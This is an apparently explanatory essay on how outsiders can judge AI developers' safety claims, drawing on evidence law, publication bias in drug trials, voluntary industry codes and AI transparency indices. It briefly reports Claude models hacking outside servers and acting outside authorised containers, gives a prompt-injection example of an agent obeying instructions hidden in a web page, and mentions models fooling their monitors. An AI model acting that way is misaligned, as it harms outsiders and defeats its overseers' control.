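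### How courts treat self-serving evidence

Judges face the same problem when a witness cannot appear. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. But if the speaker is unavailable, a court can admit a *statement against interest*, which is so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

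In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against interest to the remarks that damage the speaker. A confession may also contain remarks that shift blame to someone else, and being next to an admission does not make those remarks credible. It is useful to read a company's account of an incident with the same care. If a developer writes that its model broke into another company's server and that staff contained it within an hour, only the statement about the break-in is against the developer's interest.

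Courts also admit routine business records, such as payrolls and bills of lading, because employees make them at the time as part of their jobs and the business needs them to be right. The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After a collision at a level crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway official, then died before the trial. The railway offered the statement in its own defence, arguing that taking such statements was part of its regular business. The Court refused to admit it because such reports were used mainly in litigation, not in running a railway.

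A company's routine records are more trustworthy when the company needs them to be accurate for its own work. Engineers rely on server logs to find out what a model did, so keeping false logs would hurt the engineers themselves. A company may also write a blog post after every incident, but it writes those posts for outsiders, so the routine alone doesn't make them trustworthy.

On 10 August 2026, the US representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and the company answered two weeks later. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for. The company's answer also did not address how often, over the past year, a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Logs can contain customers' data and security details, so even a careful company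 might refuse to release them. Still, a letter written to answer a legislator deserves less weight than the logs would.

### How conduct misleads

These arguments support giving conduct extra weight only when few other causes could explain it. A company may launch early because it skipped tests or because it finished them early. A senior safety researcher may resign over a cancelled project or for a better salary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of careful developers and 45% of careless ones have a senior safety researcher resign in a given year. A resignation, even one with dramatic news coverage, would then raise the chance that a developer is careless from 50% to only 60%.

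Observers also choose which conduct to notice. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to see how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union and how Britain judged Nazi Germany before the war. Under the theory of costly signalling, observers should rely on actions that an insincere adversary would be unlikely to take. The evidence better fitted a theory that leaders favour vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies favour the military inventories they specialise in counting. Leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to dismiss even reassuring actions that would be hard to fake as a trick or as self-interest.

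Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, so the study shows how people select evidence but not how much their selection misled them. Jervis had earlier argued that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, and more so when the information is ambiguous. That makes conduct especially risky to interpret, because the reason for a delay or a resignation is usually less clear than the result of a test.

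An outsider who criticizes a developer's conduct chooses which examples to cite, just as a developer chooses which test results to publish. Suppose a company makes 200 notable decisions a year, of which about 20 look bad if it is careful and about 40 if it is careless. A critic could easily list nine bad-looking decisions in either case, so the length of the list is almost no evidence of carelessness. Readers have to judge the individual decisions, or ask someone to count all the decisions of a certain kind.

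Companies also manage their conduct once outsiders start to measure it. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. A statistical relationship, such as one between the money supply and interest rates, could look dependable for years and then break down when a central bank tried to use it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

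Conduct becomes weaker evidence of care when developers are rewarded for it. Suppose 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones spend at least a month testing a model before launch. A month of testing then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favor of the developer being careful. If investors and journalists begin to rank companies by testing time, some careless developers will hold back a finished model until the month is up. Once 70% of careless developers reach a month, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

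Gaming a measure does less harm when the easiest way to score well on it is to act carefully. If developers compete to give outside testers more access, a careless developer may join in only for the publicity, but the testers can still find flaws in its model. Outsiders learn less about the developer's motives, though its models may become safer.

### Two lists about one company

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used Anthropic's conduct over the past year to argue for opposite conclusions. The dispute began with a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company then promised to revise it. Calvin criticised the company's response on 19 October, and Amodei answered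 on X two days later (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine acts that suggested it was racing to build superintelligence. Amodei replied with nine acts that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. Both lists below follow Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*; items in the same row do not correspond.

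| Calvin's list | Amodei's list |
|---|---|
| Started an in-house chip team | Played a key role in California's SB 53 and other state laws |
| Made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Put very strict biological safeguards on its models |
| Had Claude, its model, lead 26% of AI development tasks | Held back its Mythos-class models |
| Spent heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research | Published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
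| Dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were low enough | Clashed with the US Department of War |
| Added a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use of models | Supported export controls |
| Blamed hacking incidents on misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back | Refused to sell to companies based in China |
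| Commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Published extensive risk reports and system cards |
| Shared the draft bill, which would override parts of state law | Committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business. He defended the two changes to Anthropic's frameworks as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled the last three items better. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for its rivals by showing that responsible development is possible. He thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

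Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a careful developer would do, which more facts about the purchases would not settle. If Amodei is right about the strategy, a careful company would also buy enormous amounts of computing power, so the purchases have a ratio near 1 and are little evidence either way. If racing is itself careless, as Calvin's list implies, the same purchases are strong evidence against the company.

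Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A careful developer would quite likely do this, but a careless one might too if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone or wanted the publicity of a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic also did not withhold the models entirely, since a small group of partners used them for cyber defence. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points out that Amodei put no figure on the lost revenue or the avoided risk.

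A well-known rival explanation for Anthropic's support of SB 53 is that it wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of this kind of "regulatory capture", The Decoder reported. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had opposed only one amendment to a federal bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The accusation also fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's heaviest duties fall on large developers. But most of these companies had already published safety frameworks, so complying required little extra work, and the downside for Anthropic was mostly political.

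The letter to Congress counts against the company. In it, the company wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Careful companies also make wrong diagnoses, but they should be less likely to give Congress a reassuring one that they later have to correct. The company deserves less credit for the correction if outsiders had already shown that the claim was wrong.

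These rough guesses show how the three items might combine:

| Act | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back the Mythos-class models | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Supported SB 53 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Sent the letter to Congress | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

If the items are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5, which moves even odds to a 60% chance that the company is careful. A reader who thinks a careless company would have held back the models with probability 0.4 gets a combined ratio of 0.75, or a 43% chance. This one debatable estimate determines whether the answer is above or below 50%, so two people who disagree about Anthropic could usefully start by comparing their estimates for the Mythos delay.

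A good check on such guesses is to imagine a different company doing the same thing. According to 凤凰网, Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have taken them as proof of greed. A reader may have more prior trust in one company than another, but the likelihood ratio for an act should not change with the company's name unless the companies' circumstances differ. Calvin and other critics of Anthropic can apply the same check by asking whether they would give OpenAI credit for holding back a model for four months.

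Favourable conduct, like unfavourable conduct, can have many causes. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that Amodei's nine acts had required sacrifices and did not think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he suspected that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

### Five criteria for a proxy

A *proxy* is something outsiders can observe that stands in for something they can't. For example, the number of days a developer spends on testing can stand in for how carefully it tests. Five criteria help decide whether a proxy is worth tracking.

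**Separation** is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often careful developers show the behaviour as careless ones do. It is often closer to 1 than it looks, for reasons given under the next two criteria.

Conduct that looks good is stronger evidence when it is hard to fake, because many careless developers will imitate it if they easily can. An announced pause, such as the training delay in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is hard to fake only if outsiders can confirm that the training stopped.

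The more **innocent explanations** a careful developer could have for conduct that looks bad, the less that conduct proves. Outsiders can sometimes rule these explanations out, for example by checking whether a model launched after three days of testing was only a minor update.

**Coverage** is whether outsiders can observe the proxy for every developer they want to compare. If only the more open companies publish the necessary facts, only they will face criticism. Coverage also gives readers a base rate. They can't tell whether one resignation is unusual until they know how many people leave other companies.

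How soon developers start gaming a measure depends on how valuable a good score is and how easily they can improve it without being more careful. Past data may stay useful even after new data no longer are, since a developer can't redo a launch from two years ago.

The table applies the criteria to the number of days that outside testers had with a model before launch.

| Criterion | Days that outside testers had |
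|---|---|
| Separation | Fairly good, since a careful developer wants to hear about flaws in time to fix them |
| Cost of faking | Moderate: extra days may delay the launch, but a developer can limit what the testers may do |
| Innocent explanations | The testers may already know a nearly identical model |
| Coverage | Only developers that use outside testers and publish the dates |
| Time until gaming | Short, if rankings count days without asking about access |

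The proxy would be harder to game if it counted only days with full access to the model. But it would cover fewer cases, because outsiders would need to know the terms of access as well as the dates.

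## Studies that compared disclosure with the full record

To measure how much selective disclosure misleads people, a researcher needs to know both what an organisation published and what it left out. Outsiders can't see what AI developers leave out. In a few other fields, researchers have found a second record that the organisation did not control, such as a drug regulator's files or a national inventory of toxic emissions. They have compared it with what was published to estimate how large the distortion was and, in some cases, whether anyone noticed.

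### Antidepressant trials

An American company that wants to use a trial to get a drug approved must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It tells the agency in advance which measure will decide whether the trial succeeded. Afterwards it hands over the raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own analysis. Doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals, which receive only what someone chooses to submit.

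*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal reports of trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA's records. The FDA had results from 74 trials with 12,564 patients and judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
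|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Unpublished trials and flattering articles inflated the share of positive results about equally. If every article had matched the FDA's verdict, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have looked positive. Unpublished trials therefore raised the share from 51% to 73%, and flattering articles raised it from 73% to 94%. All 11 flattering articles covered trials that had missed their main target. Each article led with another result that looked better, and nine left out the main result altogether.

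Selection also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and his colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing trials that use different questionnaires. The overall advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher. Every drug still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials.

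These counts give likelihood ratios for published and missing articles. Journals presented 97% of the positive trials and 31% of the others as positive, so an article reporting success was about 3.2 times as likely if the trial had succeeded. A missing article was about 23 times as likely if the trial had not succeeded. A reader who knew that a trial had taken place could therefore learn far more from a missing article than from a favourable one, but a doctor without the FDA's list could not tell that anything was missing.

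People who read system cards are in much the same position as those doctors, because no AI regulator holds a complete register of tests with the pass mark for each fixed in advance. Without one, nobody can say whether selection inflates AI safety results by more or less than 32%, so marking down a developer's scores by that figure would be a mistake.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. An AI developer cannot blame an editor for a result missing from its system card, because it publishes the card on its own website.

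*Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found selective reporting well beyond antidepressants, in 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments.

### What trial registration changed

The US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of clinical trials, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it before starting. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 federal law then made registration compulsory for many trials and required a public database of basic results.

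Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials, 15 of 30, to be positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported 7 accurately (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs), 6 were never published, and 2 appeared only in a pooled analysis with a favourable headline result. Selective reporting inflated the newer drugs' apparent effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

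The researchers list registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, but six of the other eight never did. This fits the idea that registration makes trials hard to hide, though some of the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies hid more.

Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role in the improvement, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have brought much of it anyway. They also complain that enforcement was weak. The US government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals that require advance registration still published unregistered trials.

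A similar register for AI would need a clear rule about what counts as a test. A drug trial recruits hundreds of patients, so a company can't easily hide it, but an engineer can try out a new safety test in an afternoon, and no developer could sensibly register every attempt. It would be more practical to register only the formal tests before each launch. Developers could still rehearse those tests in private and fix the model's weak answers, but they couldn't quietly drop a test they had promised to run.

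### Whether people notice silence

Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender held private information and could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act.

Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

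Readers of system cards rarely get that kind of feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer left out. Their task is also harder than the receivers', because the senders in the game always had something to disclose, while a developer may have nothing. Professional evaluators may do better than the players did, since they can follow the same few developers for years.

Film releases offer a test of disclosure with real money at stake. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release, but sometimes they refuse, and the first audiences buy tickets without any reviews to read. This closely resembles an AI developer launching a model before publishing its safety report.

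In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics before release. Critics reviewed those films soon afterwards, so the researchers could see how they scored. The withheld films averaged 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

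Audiences apparently didn't infer that films withheld from critics were likely to be worse. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), by the same researchers, found that withholding a film was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at American cinemas, after adjusting for quality and other differences. Viewers also rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, which suggests that more of them had expected something better. The revenue advantage was smaller in foreign markets such as Mexico, where films often opened after the American reviews had appeared.

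The researchers explain this with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose film quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. The least sophisticated moviegoers assume a withheld film is average and guess 50. Those who think one step further realise that studios would then withhold every film below 50, so they guess 25. Full unravelling would require everyone to continue this reasoning down to 0. The researchers' model fitted the box-office data better than one in which everyone reasons perfectly.

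Brown and colleagues do not claim that withholding films from critics caused the extra revenue. Studios might, for example, withhold bad films that happen to have excellent trailers. If so, heavy marketing should have helped withheld films most, but it was associated with lower revenue for them. The researchers could not rule out every such explanation, and they had no data on high-quality withheld films because studios never withheld any.

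Studios withheld about 6% of films from critics in the first six years of the data and about 18% in the last four. Withheld films had a clear revenue advantage only in the later years. The researchers suspect that studios learned how little audiences minded the lack of reviews faster than audiences learned to distrust it. AI developers could learn the same lesson if one of them launches a model without a safety report and loses no customers, because its rivals will notice.

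The films are better evidence that the public will accept a developer's silence than that a missing safety report hides a bad result. A studio has a finished film and a good idea of how bad it is, while a developer without a safety report may still be writing it. Viewers also find out within two hours that a film is bad, whereas someone could use an AI model for years without learning that it would help a stranger make a weapon. And many customers choose a model because it is useful, so they may notice that the safety report is missing and buy anyway.

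### A voluntary safety code without penalties

The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox investigated whether membership changed how companies behaved.

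The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but set no targets for cutting pollution. A company could satisfy the requirement for continual waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

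Federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could check the programme against those reports. They used reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more.

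Firms that were dirtier than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. Large and well-known firms, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name, were also more likely to be members. The researchers found no evidence that members cleaned up faster than non-members.

A dirty firm might join a shared code to learn from cleaner firms, or to hide among them. King and Lenox call the second possibility a "smoke screen". When all companies adopt the same code, they look alike, and outsiders can no longer learn from the different ways they would have responded to public pressure.

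Membership therefore did not indicate that a company was clean, and the same may be true of publishing an AI safety framework. Like the chemical codes, many frameworks let the company judge whether it has done enough, although California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

Researchers would struggle to repeat this study for AI. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the whole chemical industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at members could easily have credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox avoided this mistake because they could compare members with more than a thousand firms that had stayed outside the programme. Only a few companies lead AI development, and most already have frameworks, so researchers would have hardly any developers without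 one to compare them with. AI regulators also don't collect any figure, like pounds of arsenic, that would show which developers had become safer.

The industry replied in 2002 that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He thinks successful programmes usually have impartial checks on compliance and face pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

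### Reports that reveal the harmless part

A company can also publish a lot and still omit what matters most. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) looked for this in the environmental reporting of 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

An earlier working paper by Marquis and Toffel explains how to measure it. The first step is to work out what share of its relevant environmental indicators, such as its emissions of each pollutant, the company discloses. The second is to work out what share of its total environmental damage those indicators represent. Then

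selective disclosure = share of indicators disclosed − share of damage disclosed

In the study's example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it does, so the company looks more open than it is, and its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A steelmaker that published only its greenhouse gas emissions would have a negative score, because that single figure would cover most of the harm it does.

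The study found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international expectations of openness. The opposite prediction had also been reasonable, because the worst polluters have the most to hide. But they also attract the most attention from campaigners and journalists, and would suffer most if someone caught them.

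If AI developers behave the same way, those watched most closely may publish the most representative accounts of their risks, and a tidy report from a company that nobody checks deserves more suspicion. But the study shows a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, which are too few countries to repeat the comparison.

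The measure also has weaknesses. Marquis and Toffel bought their damage figures from Trucost, a firm that estimated each company's pollution from its revenue and the typical emissions of its industries. A company much dirtier than its competitors could therefore look normal. A company that disclosed nothing scored zero, the same as one that disclosed everything. The researchers repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results.

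The same score would be easy to calculate for a system card. If a card covers eight of ten kinds of risk, and the missing two account for half of the expected harm, its score is also 0.30. Agreeing on the weights is the difficult part. Trucost could draw on academic estimates of the cost of a ton of each pollutant, but there is no accepted price for the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic.

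A developer's safety framework can serve as a rough substitute for the full record, because it lists the dangers the company considers most serious. If a system card has forty pages on politeness and political balance but two paragraphs on those dangers, it is selective by the developer's own standard.

### Checking accounts against staff and premises

Auditors have long tested a company's claims against its conduct. For example, they can compare its reported sales with the workers and warehouses that real sales would require, which are harder to fake than a number in the accounts. If a company reports 30% more revenue while its staff shrinks and its floor space stays the same, an auditor should ask how revenue grew.

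In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (2009), Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman compared companies that had committed accounting fraud with honest competitors. For each company, they measured the gap between its reported financial growth and its growth on non-financial measures such as staff and premises. The gap was significantly larger at the fraudulent companies, and adding it to a statistical model that already included other known warning signs helped to identify them.

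Even a good warning sign produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of companies commit fraud, and that 60% of those companies and 15% of honest ones have a large gap. The likelihood ratio is 4, but only about 7.5% of companies with a large gap are fraudulent. Honest companies can have a gap because they raised prices or moved work to contractors. The gap is a reason to examine the company's records, which an auditor has the right to do.

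An outsider could make the same comparison when an AI developer says it has greatly expanded its safety testing. More testing should normally need more people, computing power or time before launch. If all three have fallen, the claim needs an explanation. The developer may have a good one, because AI agents can now do much of the work human testers used to do. So staff numbers are a less reliable check on testing than they once were, and computing power may be a better one.

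Accounting researchers had the further advantage of knowing which companies had been caught cheating, so they could count how often the warning sign appeared among those companies and among the rest. Nobody has a comparable list of careful and careless AI developers, so the likelihood ratio for a gap between a developer's claims and its resources is still a matter of judgement. Outsiders can, however, compare a developer with its own past. If its testing staff, computing power and published results used to grow together, and it now reports more testing with less of all three, they can ask what changed.

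## What AI developers' safety documents report, omit and change

Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the tests it ran but left out of a system card, so researchers can't repeat the antidepressant study for AI. They have instead studied what the companies published, counting how many claims a reader could check, noting which topics companies skip, and comparing successive versions of the same safety framework.

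### How many claims a reader can check

Two small audits from workshops at ICML, a machine-learning conference, tested how far outsiders can verify what developers write. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could reproduce each claim from the information that came with it. Only 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described how it ran the test, or outsiders could not access what they would need to rerun it.

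Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Claims from the same document probably share faults, which would widen that range.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on the website Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims scored lowest, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

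These figures are weak evidence about the few companies at the frontier, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and write a card for it, and HELM's reports come from outside evaluators. Neither audit estimates how many claims are false, and a developer's claim can be true even if nobody else can check it.

Some safety claims would be hard to check even if every developer were careful, because publishing test questions about biological weapons might help an attacker. Capability scores, by contrast, often come from public benchmarks that anyone can rerun. Developers can still fix ambiguous wording and state a missing pass mark without revealing any questions.

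### What companies leave out

The broadest measure of omission is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, from their training data to the effects of their models in use. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

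The rise and fall partly reflect changes in the index. In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the improvement. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and again had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

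Not all of the decline comes from the new method. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025. Scores also fell at companies in both editions, by 5 points at Anthropic, 6 at Google and 14 at OpenAI. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The new indicators could easily explain the small drops, but Meta's loss of nearly half its score is harder to explain that way.

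IBM scored highest on the index, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Companies were relatively open about test results, but often said too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

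The gaps are larger for AI agents, products that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. Public information was missing for 17% of all entries and for 56% of those about safety (135 of 240). Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers documented outside testing for just three.

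Most of these agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the model's developer has usually published a card for it. But that card can't replace tests of the agent, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, a model that refuses to write a phishing email may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page once someone has connected it to an inbox.

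Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded in some way, and developers sent substantive comments on only four agents. Nine agents had published capability benchmark scores, but often no safety results. The researchers call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes high-level principles and selective evidence. An innocent explanation is that customers ask for capability scores but few ask for safety tests.

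### Security and internal use

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for answers in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, to 83% for OpenAI.

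The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to describe how. A detailed description might help a thief, and some of the companies develop few models of their own.

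Companies also disclose little about the models they use internally. They usually publish a system card when a model goes on sale, by which time staff may have been using the model for months to write code, generate training data or run safety tests. A flawed or compromised model used in these ways could damage later models. California requires summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code requires a description of how a developer uses its model, including to develop other models. Neither requirement specifies which facts to include, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

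Under one proposal, a developer would report, among other things, how long its models work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it.

Developers already volunteer some information about how they use their own models. OpenAI wrote that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases. Anthropic wrote that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. These statements show that the models do important work, but not who checks it.

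A developer has good reasons to keep some of this private. Rivals could learn that a new model is coming, and an attacker could learn how to avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving the public a summary and giving regulators or auditors the details. But the share of changes that a human reviews is a single percentage that rivals could do little with, so a developer that withholds it is probably more worried about being criticized than about being copied.

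### Why a low score may not mean poor practice

These indices give a company no credit for work it keeps private. Suppose one company follows 80% of the practices on a list and documents half of those, while another follows 50% and documents them all. The first scores 40 and the second 50, so the less careful company ranks higher.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, which scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Because the researchers took each framework at face value, they may have underrated companies with strong practices and sparse documents, and overrated companies that promise a lot and don't follow through. They argue that outsiders would need independent audits to tell which has happened.

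They also scored whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn points for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model.

Rankings can change a lot with the choice of evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looked beyond the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's written commitments were more explicit, but DeepMind ranked higher when research and model cards also counted.

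The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence than the other indices, including safety benchmarks, news reports, incidents and a survey of the companies. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Disclosure still strongly influences these grades. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and it gives the experts evidence they would not otherwise have. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that call.

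The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish between "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It could not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish enough about it.

Mistral and xAI did badly in both this index and the transparency index. This agreement is limited evidence, because both indices depend on what the companies publish, and a secretive company would do badly in both however careful it was. But a company that wants outsiders to trust it with dangerous technology has a reason to show them its work, so a very low score is still some evidence of carelessness. Individual entries are often more useful than a total such as 14 out of 100, because an entry like "No outside testing documented" gives a reader a specific question to put to the company.

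### Picking the best version of a model

Even a company that publishes many results may have chosen which ones to publish. The best-documented dispute about such selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the company LMArena. Visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The scores measure popularity, not safety, but selective publication raises the same problem for both.

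*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that an undisclosed leaderboard policy let a small group of favoured companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries during the study period. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private versions on the real leaderboard and reported large gains from even a few.

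LMArena rejected the 100-point figure, writing in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers behind it had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. The note reports that simulating 50 identical models on the leaderboard produced negligible differences between their scores.

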